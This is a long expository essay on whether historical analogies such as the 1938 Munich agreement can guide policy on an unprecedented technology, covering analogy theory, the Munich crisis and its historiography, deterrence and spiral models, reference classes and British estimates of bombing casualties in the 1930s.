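# Whether historical analogies such as Munich can guide policy on a technology without precedent

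## How a historical analogy works in a policy argument

A historical analogy is an inference that two events from different times, being alike in one respect, may also be alike in another. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong defined it in roughly those words in 1992, and *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) still uses his definition. Such analogies are common in foreign policy, and one of the most familiar comes from Munich, where in September 1938 Britain and France agreed to let Hitler annex the Sudetenland, a German-speaking region of Czechoslovakia, but were still at war with Germany within a year. The lesson later generations have drawn is that concessions to an aggressor invite larger demands and a worse war later. "Appeasement", the policy of making concessions to a rival to avoid war, became a term of abuse.

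Suppose a government faces a technology nobody has governed before. A rival state is building the same technology and proposes a limit on both programmes that would end the government's lead. No such limit has been tried, so the cabinet doesn't know how well one would work. Then a minister says, "This is Munich." If the comparison is sound, the cabinet has learned what the rival wants, where a concession would lead and what to do about it. Otherwise, it has become much more confident without knowing any more than before. Whether a precedent can guide policy on an unprecedented technology therefore depends on what happens between the minister's remark and the decision.

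### From a remembered case to a decision

The argument has four steps.

1. A source case comes to mind. The source case is the past event from which the analogy draws its lesson, here the Munich agreement. The target case is the present situation, here the dispute over the technology.
2. The minister maps one case onto the other. A mapping pairs the people, aims, causes and events of the source case with those of the target case: Hitler with the rival's leader, the Sudetenland with the proposed limit, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain with whoever in the room wants to accept.
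3. A causal claim crosses over. The concession of 1938 led to larger demands, so a concession now will lead to larger demands.
4. A policy follows, which is to refuse.

The minister has stated only the first step. The psychologist Dedre Gentner, who developed the most influential theory of how people match one situation to another, divides the process into retrieval, mapping and evaluation in *Analogy* (2025). In evaluation, a person asks whether the conclusions contradict anything already known about the target case. The historian Ernest May, whose work Blair and colleagues summarise, found that policy-makers tend to skip this stage and rely on the first comparison that occurs to them.

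Drawing an analogy without explaining why the differences between the cases don't matter hides how much the speaker is claiming. In 2025, critics of an American proposal that Ukraine give up territory for peace with Russia called it another Munich. In doing so, they treated certain differences as unimportant, such as Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) points out that this judgment may be defensible, but it is much harder to defend than the bare statement that the situation is like Munich.

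According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for telling good analogies from bad ones. Logicians write the argument in this form: S resembles T in certain known respects; S has a further feature Q; therefore T has Q, or something like Q. Good and bad analogies both fit this form, and counting shared features doesn't separate them. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that swans and line segments share a formal structure if "has the same colour as" stands in for "is congruent with". Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect the same of congruent lines. Deciding which similarities are relevant requires knowledge of the subject, which logic can't supply.

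### Likenesses, differences and blanks

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, set out the two cases in an analogy in two columns. Known similarities between the columns form the positive analogy, and known differences form the negative analogy. Properties of the source case that nobody has yet compared with the target case form the neutral analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces these terms to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. For the cabinet's dispute, the columns might look like this:

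| | Munich, 1938 | The dispute over the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | A rival state wants a concession and gives assurances about its later conduct | The same |
| Known difference | The concession is a third country's territory | The concession is a limit on both sides' own work |
| Not yet compared | The rival has large aims beyond those it declares | Unknown |
| Inferred | The concession leads to larger demands | Perhaps the same |

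The Munich analogy depends on whether the rival has aims beyond its current demand, and that is unknown. Conceding the Sudetenland failed to bring peace because Hitler wanted more; had he wanted nothing else, the concession might have worked. A minister who says "this is Munich" is assuming that the rival also has further aims, and the name of a famous case makes that assumption look like a finding.

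Hesse set conditions for an acceptable analogy. The features of the source case must be causally related, so that the known similarities bear on the feature being inferred. The target case must also not turn out to lack any property or cause essential to the source case. Physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow, and Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable when they learned that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

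Both conditions are arguably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin noted that lightning shared twelve properties with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Points attracted that fluid, so he predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to points. Which properties count as essential also depends on how someone uses the comparison. But the causal condition is hard to give up in a policy argument, because people cite Munich to predict what a concession would cause.

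The more someone wants to conclude from an analogy, the more likeness it needs. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that the other planets might hold living things because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. Susan Stebbing later thought the argument "not unplausible", because Reid claimed so little. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it, because people knew so little about the planets that there could be any number of relevant differences. The minister's remark can likewise be read as a modest claim or a stronger one. It needs only enough likeness to make it worth checking whether the rival has undeclared aims, but the blank must be filled in before the remark is a reason to refuse the limit this afternoon.

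### Why one case comes to mind and another does not

Gentner distinguishes surface similarity, a likeness of names, images or settings that play no causal role, from structural similarity, a likeness in the causal relations that produced the outcome. The surface features of Munich include a dictator, a summit and a signed paper. Its structure includes a rival who reads each concession as weakness and therefore asks for more.

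People reason well from the structure of a past case once they have it in front of them, but they recall cases by surface resemblance. In early experiments, participants memorised cases and later saw new ones. They mostly recalled the old cases that looked like the new one. Cases that shared a pattern of relations with it would have helped them, but they mostly failed to recall those. Critics objected that memorising cases in a laboratory is nothing like ordinary life. So Trench and Minervino, in a 2015 study that Gentner describes, used popular films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Each participant read a scenario that paralleled a film's plot and had to come up with a persuasive analogy for it. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when the surface resemblance was low.

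Two qualifications to this result offer the cabinet little help. In everyday life, things that look alike often work alike, so a surface match often comes with a useful structural match, but people learned that link from familiar objects. Experts recall by structure more often than novices do, but while the cabinet may have experts on the rival state, it cannot have any on governing a technology that no one has governed. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who wrote on misperception between states, argued in 1976 that people learn outcomes from history without careful attention to causes, and seldom compare several precedents before choosing one.

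Structural similarity is the better guide, but a closer structural match does not always make an argument stronger. Scientists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is also freezing, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold works against life, so the analogy gives more reason to expect life on ancient Mars, even though the match is looser. Likewise, another parallel with 1938 strengthens the minister's case only if the shared feature made war more likely then and would do so now.

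### What decision-makers use an analogy for

In *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of American decisions on Vietnam, Khong listed six ways analogies help decision-makers. Analogies help them define the situation, judge the stakes and find a response, then assess that response's chance of success, moral rightness and dangers.

Someone who says "This is Munich" answers all six questions. They are claiming that the rival is an aggressor whose aims go beyond the current dispute, and that the country's security is at stake rather than a few years' lead in one technology. They want the country to refuse concessions. They expect refusal to work because they believe firmness would have stopped Hitler, and they think it is right because concessions reward a bully. They also warn that giving way would lead to a worse war later.

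Munich does not support these answers equally. Historians know that concession failed in 1938, but they can only argue about whether firmness would have succeeded, because it did not happen. The minister's estimate of success therefore has much weaker support than the warning against concession, although both are part of the same remark. Eylon Aslan-Levy, on Oxford University's politics blog, objected to a further stretch, in which people came to cite Munich as proof that appeasement never works rather than as an example of how it can fail under certain conditions.

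Analogies also persuade people. Blair and colleagues ran three survey experiments in which a total of 4,444 Americans read foreign policy scenarios, some with a president who justified his decision by a historical analogy. The analogy raised belief that the president had chosen the best strategy by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Analogies did better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. The experiments measured approval, which a poor analogy may well earn too. A leader who cites Munich in public may therefore be reasoning from the analogy, using it to win support for a decision already made, or both, and we cannot tell which from the speech alone.

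### The opposite lesson

The Munich lesson is one instance of a general account of how wars start, and a rival account leads to the opposite advice. Jervis set out both in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of teaching notes on his chapter, summarizes both.

In the deterrence model, conflict comes from a rival who takes restraint for weakness. One state makes a concession, wrongly expecting better behaviour in return. The other concludes that its threats worked, so it threatens again and asks for more. When the first state finally stands firm, the other wrongly believes it is bluffing, goes too far and sets off a war. In this model, firmness from the start prevents both mistakes.

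In the spiral model, conflict comes from mutual fear. One state threatens or punishes another and expects it to back down. The other, angry or frightened, expands its aims or becomes more willing to fight. The first state decides that it was too mild and punishes harder, and two countries with only minor differences can end up at war. In this model, firmness provokes the conflict it is meant to prevent, and conciliation is safer. One psychological explanation is that governments underestimate how aggressive their own conduct looks. They believe that circumstances forced it on them and assume that the other side knows this, so they mistake a provoked reaction for unprovoked malice.

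Sometimes either firmness or concession would work, and sometimes neither would. The choice matters most when one would succeed and the other would make things worse, and a government then needs to know which model applies. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes list four conditions that favor firmness. It is safest when the other state is an aggressor and knows it. It is also better when the state's claims are illegitimate, because conceding to them sets a wider precedent, and when the state is strong, because a strong state is more likely to believe that its threats won the concession. Finally, firmness is better when the concession would give the state more power to take more, because its aims may grow with its power.

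However, some states commit aggression without seeing it as aggression, or press bad claims in good faith, and appeasing them may be safer. The models also overlap at one point. A state may bully another because it thinks the other's people are cowards, and it may have formed that opinion from an earlier concession, according to MIT OpenCourseWare notes from a related course.

The condition about power is hard for the cabinet to apply. A lead in a powerful technology could let a rival take what it could not take before, which supports the minister's argument, but a limit that binds both sides equally might not give the rival such a lead. Which reading is right depends on the terms of the limit and the rival's aims, not on the comparison with Munich. A colleague who feared a spiral could cite a precedent for the opposite policy, usually the outbreak of war in 1914, but the cabinet would still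 have no information about the rival.

### One case or many

An obvious remedy is to argue from a reference class instead of a single case. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough for their outcomes to give a probability for a new one. It shows how often an outcome occurred across many cases, whereas an analogy assumes that a cause found in one case will also operate in another. LessWrong's *Outside view* gives an example of the forecasting error this method is meant to correct. Japanese students expected to finish their essays an average of ten days before the deadline, but finished an average of one day before it. A forecaster using a reference class would ignore the students' plans and look at when they had finished earlier essays.

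There is some evidence that using a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, improves decisions. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied private-equity investments and found that a reference class performed better than a few analogies familiar to the decision-maker. But private-equity firms make many comparable investments. For a technology without precedent, somebody must first decide what it is comparable to, which takes the same judgement of relevance as choosing an analogy. People who disagree about that will choose different classes. The essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* calls this "reference class tennis". In the dispute it describes, one class allegedly gave a success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson chose a different class, the rare moments when growth abruptly sped up, of which he counted about four (animal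 brains, humans, farming and industry), and reached a different forecast.

### Four meanings of "without precedent"

People who call a technology unprecedented may mean any of four things. Each kind of novelty could undermine a different step of the argument, and a technology can be new in several ways at once.

A technology may be unprecedented in that it is a new object, which is the mildest of the four kinds of novelty. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds when one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which only morphine had done before. Its chemical structure also resembled morphine's. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The analogy held because the new compound acted on the body much as morphine did. This kind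 of novelty can disrupt the first step of an analogy, recalling a source case, because a new object may look like nothing familiar or like the wrong thing.

A technology without precedent may involve new causal relations. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tiny tuning forks and looked for the patterns of a vibrating body in the separate lines of the light that atoms give off. Quantum theory later provided an entirely different kind of explanation. This possibility threatens the third step, because two cases can seem to match even when the cause at work in the first is absent from the second. Reference classes have the same problem. *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue on forecasting, illustrates this with Greek philosophers who reasoned from sleeping and waking to life and death.

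A technology without precedent may introduce a new kind of actor, such as an AI system that pursues its own aims. Both of Jervis's models draw on what people know about governments, and both need an opponent who can mistake a concession for weakness or a threat for malice. Whether such an AI system would do either is an open question. The analogy therefore first runs into difficulty at the second step, the mapping, because Hitler has no clear counterpart in the new case.

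The technology may also have a possible outcome that allows no second try, such as human extinction. The first three steps of the argument might be sound, and the risk would then lie in the fourth, the policy. Franklin ended his argument about lightning with the words "Let the experiment be made", and Schaumann could test his on rats. A government that acts on a mistaken analogy can usually change the policy after it fails, however much harm it has done, but it could not do so after an outcome like extinction. A reference class wouldn't help much either, because somebody survived to record every past case in it, so the frequency of extinction among those cases is zero however dangerous they were.

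## Munich in 1938 and the lesson drawn from it

Historians agree on the order of events in 1938 and 1939, but they disagree about what Chamberlain thought he was doing and what would have happened if he had refused. A minister who says "This is Munich" treats that history as settled.

### From Vienna to Warsaw

German troops marched into Austria on 12 March 1938, and Hitler annexed it the next day. Germany now enclosed the western half of Czechoslovakia on three sides. Most of Czechoslovakia's three and a quarter million Germans lived along that border, in the Sudetenland, and their leader, Konrad Henlein, demanded self-government for them with Hitler's backing. In May the Czechs mobilised after a false report that a German attack was imminent. Embarrassed, Hitler told his generals that he would smash Czechoslovakia, and their plan called for an invasion by 1 October. A treaty obliged France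 to defend the Czechs. Britain had no such treaty, but it could hardly stay out of a war between France and Germany.

Chamberlain flew to Germany three times in September. At Berchtesgaden, on 15 September, Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, and Britain and France then pressed the Czech government to give up the districts with a German majority. Chamberlain brought that concession to Bad Godesberg on 22 September, but Hitler now also demanded that his troops move in at once. Opinion in the British cabinet hardened. On 27 September Chamberlain's envoy, Sir Horace Wilson, warned Hitler that if France fought for Czechoslovakia, Britain would feel bound to support France. The next day Hitler agreed to a conference. Chamberlain, Hitler, Mussolini and the French premier, Édouard Daladier, met in Munich on 29 September, with no Czech representative in the talks.

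The agreement, which they signed in the early hours of 30 September, let German troops occupy the Sudetenland in stages between 1 and 10 October. An international commission would fix the final border, and Britain and France offered to guarantee what remained. Czechoslovakia lost a fifth of its territory, according to The New York Review of Books, including the border mountains and the forts the Czechs had been building there since 1935. The agreement required them to hand over all installations undamaged. This left the Czechoslovak army, which might have held the mountain line, with open country to defend. Poland and Hungary took more territory that autumn.

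Hitler had promised that he had no more territorial demands, but on 15 March 1939 his troops occupied Prague, and Slovakia became a German client state. This was the first time he had seized land where few Germans lived. Two weeks later Chamberlain guaranteed Poland, a country Britain had no means of defending. In August Hitler and Stalin signed a non-aggression pact and secretly agreed to divide Poland between them. Germany invaded on 1 September, and Britain and France declared war two days later.

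### Chamberlain's own precedent

Chamberlain was also guided by an earlier case, the Great War. Record (2005), in *Appeasement Reconsidered*, a study for the US Army War College, writes that Chamberlain could not imagine any European statesman, even Hitler, wanting to risk a repetition of it. The historian Harold James, writing for Project Syndicate in 2022, compares this to the logic of nuclear deterrence, since Chamberlain, one generation removed from that horror, wanted above all to stop another escalation. The slaughter probably influenced him more than the diplomacy of 1914 did, but the diplomacy also gave him reason to avoid escalation. In 1914 an ultimatum to a small Slav state had drawn in one ally after another until most of Europe was fighting. Anyone who believed that governments had slid into that war because each was afraid to look weak would have wanted to keep negotiating with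 Hitler in 1938.

The two crises were similar on the surface but differed in structure, because the remedy assumes that the other side also dreads war, and Hitler wanted one. At the height of the crisis he told Henlein that he would welcome a war of two to eight years. Chamberlain was right that most Germans dreaded war, but they had no say in the decision. When Hitler sent a motorised division through Berlin to stir up enthusiasm, people ducked into the underground rather than watch, and crowds in Munich cheered Chamberlain for saving the peace.

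### What Chamberlain thought he was buying

Record takes the traditional view that Chamberlain expected concessions to satisfy Hitler. That expectation was not foolish at the time. Until March 1939 Hitler had claimed only lands where Germans lived, and most British leaders thought the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors imposed on Germany in 1919, had been a mistake.

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, reject this account. They distinguish three policies called appeasement: resolving a grievance for good, settling with a lesser enemy to face a greater one, and buying time to arm. They argue that British policy was mainly the third. On their reading, British leaders understood the Nazi menace, believed that Germany had already pulled ahead by 1936, and expected rearmament to reverse the balance by the end of the decade. They made concessions to postpone a war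 they thought was coming. Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009), in *Correspondence*, contested that reading. The dispute matters for anyone who cites Munich because whether the policy failed depends on its aim. If Chamberlain was trying to satisfy Hitler, he had failed by March 1939, but if he was buying time, the outbreak of war does not prove failure, and the policy has to be judged by how Britain used that time.

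Britain did rather little with the time it gained at Munich, according to the military historian Williamson Murray (2014). Wilson advised Chamberlain to leave defence policy alone after the agreement for fear of provoking the Germans, and Chamberlain resisted any increase in the army's budget until late February 1939. This is odd if he had signed the agreement to gain time to rearm. It suggests that he put more hope in the agreement than Ripsman and Levy's account allows, though it doesn't refute them outright, since the government had long favoured the air force over the army. *When states appease* (2014) suggests a motive for both the concession and the slow spending: Chamberlain wanted to reduce the German danger while his party and the voters gave him strong reasons to spend money at home.

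The British historian R. A. C. Parker was harsher on Chamberlain, arguing in *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993) that he had real alternatives, above all a close alliance with France that other threatened states could gather around, and chose to reject them. Parker thought Chamberlain's obstinacy and skill in debate had probably stifled serious chances of preventing the war. Record would answer that the dominions wouldn't fight for Czechoslovakia, the chiefs of staff advised against war and voters didn't support it. But Chamberlain dominated his cabinet and chose which advice to press on it, so he helped create some of the constraints Record lists.

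### How the lesson became fixed

Crowds cheered Chamberlain when he came home, and most of the country was relieved. Winston Churchill, then a backbench critic, told the House of Commons on 5 October that Britain had suffered a total defeat. Public opinion changed after Germany occupied Prague. By 30 June 1939 The Spectator (1939) was reporting that the only hope of preventing a major war was to convince Hitler that Britain would respond to another act of aggression with its whole strength.

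Defeat in France then turned a dispute over policy into accusations against individual politicians. In July 1940, weeks after the evacuation from Dunkirk, the journalists Michael Foot, Frank Owen and Peter Howard published the polemic *Guilty Men* under the pen name "Cato". The book, which sold very well, named fifteen politicians, including Chamberlain, and blamed them for appeasing Hitler and for sending soldiers to fight him without enough weapons.

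Churchill gave the case against Munich its lasting form. In 1946 he said that no war in history had been easier to prevent, and that nobody need have fired a shot. In a passage from the first volume of his memoirs, which the International Churchill Society reprints, he contrasted Chamberlain's refusal to guarantee Czechoslovakia in March 1938 with the guarantee to Poland a year later, when the Czechs' strategic value was gone. Churchill's warnings had come true by the time he published the book in 1948, long before historians could read the cabinet's papers. His own view was subtler than the lesson people took from him. In a 1950 statement that Record quotes, he called appeasement from strength "magnanimous and noble" and said it was futile only when it came from weakness and fear.

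Record thinks that if Hitler had died the day after the conference, Munich would now be a footnote and "appeasement" an ordinary word. That seems right, and it shows how much the lesson depends on later events. The lesson also combines four claims, any of which could be false while the others are true: that the Allies could have deterred Hitler, that they would have done better fighting in 1938 than later, that the concession convinced him they would not fight, and that other aggressors resemble him.

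### Could the Allies have deterred Hitler?

The September crisis is good evidence that threats worked. Hitler wanted to invade Czechoslovakia, had planned the invasion for a set date, and called it off. Record thinks Wilson's warning of 27 September may have been decisive. According to one of his adjutants, Hitler told Hermann Göring afterwards that at the last moment he had expected the British fleet to shoot. Hitler had also backed down in 1934, when Mussolini opposed a Nazi coup in Austria. He later admitted that when he sent soldiers into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, they would have had to withdraw if French troops had marched.

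Defenders of the lesson can also point to opposition within the German army. Its leaders thought Germany was not ready for war, and General Ludwig Beck, his successor Franz Halder and the intelligence chief Wilhelm Canaris discussed a coup in case Hitler invaded Czechoslovakia. In August the General Staff and the Foreign Office secretly sent representatives to London to reveal Hitler's plan to his known opponents, including Churchill. On this view Chamberlain gave up a chance to let Hitler's own officers stop him, though nobody can say whether they would have carried out the coup.

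Record nevertheless calls Hitler "undeterrable". Hitler wanted an empire reaching to the Urals, which no government would hand him, and he planned a general war by 1943–45 at the latest. Record argues that he retreated in 1934 and 1938 only because he had not finished rearming. The historian Niall Ferguson notes that Hitler described himself as a lifelong gambler who staked everything. Ernest May, whom Record quotes, thought the anti-appeasers also had illusions, because they believed the threat of war would stop Hitler and few suspected that he wanted war.

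Much of this disagreement comes from using "deter" to mean both stopping a particular attack and making Hitler give up his aims. The Allies could deter him from a particular attack at a particular time, and in September 1938 they did. There is no sign that they could have made him give up his aims. Churchill's claim that the war could have been prevented without a shot therefore depends on something more than firmness, most likely a coup in Berlin. The British guarantee to Poland was a poor test of firmness, because by the time Germany invaded, the Czech army had gone, Stalin had made his pact with Hitler, and Hitler had already seen Britain and France back down once.

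### Would the Allies have fought a better war in 1938?

Richard Langworth, introducing Churchill's case for fighting in 1938, says Munich is known both as a delay that gave Britain time to arm and as a blunder that left Germany stronger. Murray sides with Churchill, arguing that Germany gained more from the extra year than Britain and France did. In the figures below, those for tanks and for the British army in 1938 are Murray's, and the rest are Record's.

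| | September 1938 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| German armoured divisions | 3, all with light tanks | 6 in 1939; 10 in May 1940, 3 of them with Czech tanks |
| German divisions in the field | 37, of which 5 faced France | 103 in September 1939 |
| Czechoslovak divisions | 35, plus 5 fortress divisions | None |
| British divisions for the continent | 2, under-equipped | 4 promised within 65 days of the outbreak of war |

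The German economy was in worse shape than the army. Murray reports that before the war, German industry could not fill 59% of the armed forces' orders. A Reich defence committee concluded that catastrophe would have been inevitable if the tension had lasted beyond 10 October 1938. In January 1939 Hitler cut the forces' allocation of steel by 30% and of aluminium by 47%. A British blockade would have hit this economy before it could draw on Czech stockpiles or Soviet supplies. Germany later gained a large stock of Czech arms. Record says that they were enough for 20 new German divisions, while Murray says that at least four infantry divisions and all the Waffen-SS divisions that invaded France used them.

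The case for delay starts from what British and French officials believed in 1938. In March the British chiefs of staff advised that no pressure Britain could apply would stop Germany from overrunning Bohemia, and that restoring Czechoslovakia would take a long war. Fear of air attack made that prospect worse, and on the eve of Munich British intelligence estimated that Germany had 1,963 combat-ready aircraft when it had 1,194. E-International Relations' *Appeasement and the Munich Crisis* recounts that French planners worried the Czechs might collapse within weeks and leave France alone against an army with more armour, faster mobilisation and more reserves. The Royal Air Force was only beginning to receive the Hurricanes and Spitfires that it used to defend Britain in 1940. Baku Dialogues' *‘Appeasement’ and the Current Crisis* adds that the Allies were even less ready than the Germans,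 and that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks the French would have fought better a year earlier.

Murray replies that Germany could not have fought the Battle of Britain in 1938 anyway. Its bombers were obsolete and based far from the Channel, and barely half of its aircraft were fit to fly. The British cabinet also didn't use the year to speed up fighter production. It extended the existing two-year contract to three years, although the factories were already working faster than the contract required. This shows that the government wasted much of the year, but the year was not worthless, because the factories went on delivering fighters under the old orders.

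Murray has the better argument on men, machines and raw materials, but it supports a narrower claim than the one people usually draw from Munich. He accepts that Czechoslovakia's strategic position seemed hopeless, that the French would have made few attacks and that the German economy would not have collapsed. He is therefore describing a long blockade against a weaker Germany, and the Czechs would still have lost their country at the start. In March the chiefs of staff were answering a different question, whether Britain could save Czechoslovakia, and Churchill thought the answer to that was so obvious that no expert was needed. On 23 September the chiefs considered who would win in the end, and said they were confident of the outcome.

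Counting divisions also leaves out the will to fight. The dominions would not have joined a war for the Sudetenland in 1938, and British opinion turned against appeasement only after Germany occupied Prague. But if Czechoslovakia had still been fighting, Stalin might not have made his pact with Hitler. Hitler said in 1945 that September 1938 had been the best moment for him to attack, but this does not support Chamberlain, because Hitler assumed that Britain and France would have done nothing.

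Oliver Stanley, the president of the Board of Trade, asked what the military balance would be if the Allies gave up Czechoslovakia and had to fight a year later. He asked so late that the chiefs of staff never finished a study of the question, and the cabinet never discussed it.

### Did the concession teach Hitler that they would not fight?

People who apply Munich to a new case rely mostly on this claim, because it explains how a concession would cause the next demand. The most famous evidence for it is Hitler's remark to his generals on the eve of the attack on Poland: "Our enemies are worms. I saw them at Munich." Record concludes that inaction over the Rhineland, Austria and Czechoslovakia had already ruined the credibility of the British guarantee.

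In *The Credibility of Power*, the political scientist Daryl Press (2004) argues instead that German leaders in the crises of the 1930s did not judge British and French threats by whether those countries had kept their word before. They believed the threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. Hitler's thinking about Poland partly supports this, since he could not accept that the British would fight for a country they were unable to save. His remark about worms is harder to reconcile with Press's argument, although he was trying to steady nervous generals and may not have described his own reasoning accurately. The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”* quotes Press's book on the puzzle that leaders who ignore a rival's record still assume the rival is studying theirs. If Press is right, governments have fought wars to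 protect reputations that their rivals did not consider when judging their threats.

In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) argue that Press looked for reputation in the wrong way. He treats a state's past conduct and its interests as rival explanations, but observers learn about its interests partly from its conduct. A German planner who concludes from Munich that Britain cares little about eastern Europe may say a year later only that Britain has no interest in Poland, and a historian reading his papers will find no mention of Munich. Press also studied crises, and once a crisis starts, leaders have fresher evidence, such as troop movements and ultimatums. Past conduct should matter most earlier, when a government is deciding whether to start a crisis. Before Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia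 that Britain would negotiate rather than fight, and a study that began with the invasion would have missed that reasoning.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the sceptics' view by examining when disputes begin. If the sceptics were right, countries that had recently backed down would face no more challenges than others. In *What American Credibility Myth?* (2016), a summary for a wider audience, they report that countries that gave in to an opponent's demands were twice as likely to face another challenge, while those that fought through to victory faced fewer. The effect was largest with the same opponent, but it extended to other states and outlasted changes of leader. It was weaker across different kinds of issue. A sceptic they had criticised replied in War on the Rocks that a country's record probably does influence its adversaries, but that this does not oblige the United States to intervene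 in one country to coerce another.

These results make it hard to argue that backing down does a state no harm. But they are averages over many disputes, so we can't infer from them what Hitler concluded in 1938. Weakness may also explain both why a state backs down and why it is challenged again, and statistical controls can reduce this problem but not rule it out.

The evidence about Hitler fits the Munich lesson less well than the lesson's fame suggests. He had wanted the whole of Czechoslovakia in September 1938, and complained on his return to Berlin that Chamberlain had spoiled his entry into Prague. The occupation of March 1939 therefore carried out an existing aim, and Murray attributes its timing to Germany's shortage of money and materials. Hitler came to regard Munich as a personal defeat. His biographer Ian Kershaw, whom Record cites, reads his conduct over Poland as a response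 to that defeat. On this reading, Hitler had let the British talk him out of one war and was determined not to let it happen again. The concession may have made war more likely in 1939 partly because it increased Hitler's contempt, as the lesson holds, and partly because he resented it, which the lesson leaves out.

### Do other aggressors resemble Hitler?

Record argues that no state since 1945 has combined Hitler's ambitions, his military power and his willingness to gamble. Stalin had the power but was cautious, and Mao was reckless but militarily weak. Responsible Statecraft's *It's time to retire the Munich analogy* also argues that later US rivals have not pursued aims that only a great-power war could achieve. Jervis thought that memories of Hitler had led people to overlook how few states will make extreme sacrifices for a chance to expand.

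Concession has worked where the rival's aims were limited. Between 1896 and 1903 Britain gave way to the United States over Venezuela's border, a Central American canal and Alaska's frontier. None of this touched a vital British interest, and Britain gained a friend that later fought on its side. The political scientist Stephen Rock, on whom Record draws, derives two conditions from such cases, neither of which held in Hitler's case: the adversary must not be set on the behaviour the concession is meant to prevent, and the appeaser must have something to offer that would satisfy it.

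Defenders of the lesson reasonably reply that a concession can do harm even when the rival is not another Hitler. The states in Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data were mostly ordinary ones, and Record himself accepts that lesser aggressors can justify the use of force. It was also not clear in 1938 how extreme Hitler was. The banker Hjalmar Schacht, who served him, said after the war that nobody had taken Hitler's antisemitism seriously in the early years, and foreign governments dismissed his talk of an eastern empire as material for domestic audiences. A government that waits until it is sure of a rival's aims may act only after the rival has gained a military advantage, such as control of the Czechoslovak border forts.

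Even at the time, Chamberlain had one piece of evidence that Hitler wanted more than the Sudetenland. At Godesberg he offered Hitler what Hitler had asked for a week earlier, and Hitler turned it down. Hitler may only have wanted to humiliate the Czechs or to have the land sooner, but if his aims had ended with the Sudetenland, he would have had little reason to risk a European war over the timetable.

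## The bomber in the 1930s: a new weapon judged from a few old raids

British ministers' greatest fear in 1938 was that London would be bombed. They had more than one past case to judge from, since German aircraft had raided the city in 1917 and 1918. The Air Staff, who planned for the Royal Air Force, had used the casualty returns from those raids to make a rule for predicting the casualties of a far larger attack. This was reasoning from a reference class, but the class was tiny and bombers had changed a great deal in twenty years.

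The public heard the conclusion but not the calculations behind it. In November 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He warned that an enemy could bomb any town within reach of an airfield in the first five minutes of a war, and that no power on earth could protect the man in the street. CSIS's *A Fear for the Future* (2020) reprints the speech.

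### Fifty casualties a ton

The rule was based on small raids. Edgar Jones, in *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), counts 836 dead in the year-long campaign that a special German squadron began in May 1917. The worst raid, by 20 aircraft on 13 June, killed 162 people and injured 432.

In 1924 the Air Staff calculated how many people had been killed or injured per ton of bombs dropped on Britain in the First World War. *The Expected Attack*, the first chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of Britain's wartime social services, gives the average as 16 for the whole country over the whole war. In London it was 121 for the two daylight raids and 52 for the sixteen night raids. For future attacks on crowded cities, the Air Staff assumed 50 casualties per ton, a third of them fatal.

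The Air Staff set aside the daylight attacks, which had a far higher casualty rate, so it did not simply pick the worst raids. A London figure also made more sense for London than one that included bombs dropped on fields. But sixteen raids are a small sample, and in *The Expected Consequences* Titmuss finds many problems with it. The Air Staff counted 1,088 casualties from 21 tons of bombs, but the official history of the air war later put the weight at about 24.5 tons. Two raids caused over 40% of the casualties, and a disaster at one printing works caused 123. The total also included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush for a shelter. Removing those 158 people and using the later tonnage gives about 38 casualties a ton.

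By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 had come from, but they kept multiplying by it. The Ministry of Health was in no position to dispute the Air Staff's judgment about bombing.

The Spanish Civil War offered a chance to check the figure. In April 1937 German and Italian aircraft destroyed much of Guernica, a Basque town whose name came to stand for what bombers could do to civilians. Historians still dispute how many people died in Guernica, and a small town without air defences was a poor guide to London. According to reports, 42 tons of bombs dropped on Barcelona in March 1938 caused 3,000 casualties, including 1,000 deaths. Late that year the Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department raised its planning figure from 50 to 72 casualties a ton. About six months later it received figures for almost the entire war in Barcelona, which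 averaged only 17.2 casualties a ton. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the officials who needed the new figure ever saw it.

### Six hundred thousand dead

The other number in the calculation was the weight of bombs, and the Air Staff kept raising it. In the worst raid of the First World War, German aircraft had dropped three tons on London. The 1924 estimate allowed for 100 tons on the first day of a new war and less afterwards. By 1934 the estimate was 150 tons a day, and by 1937 it was 644.

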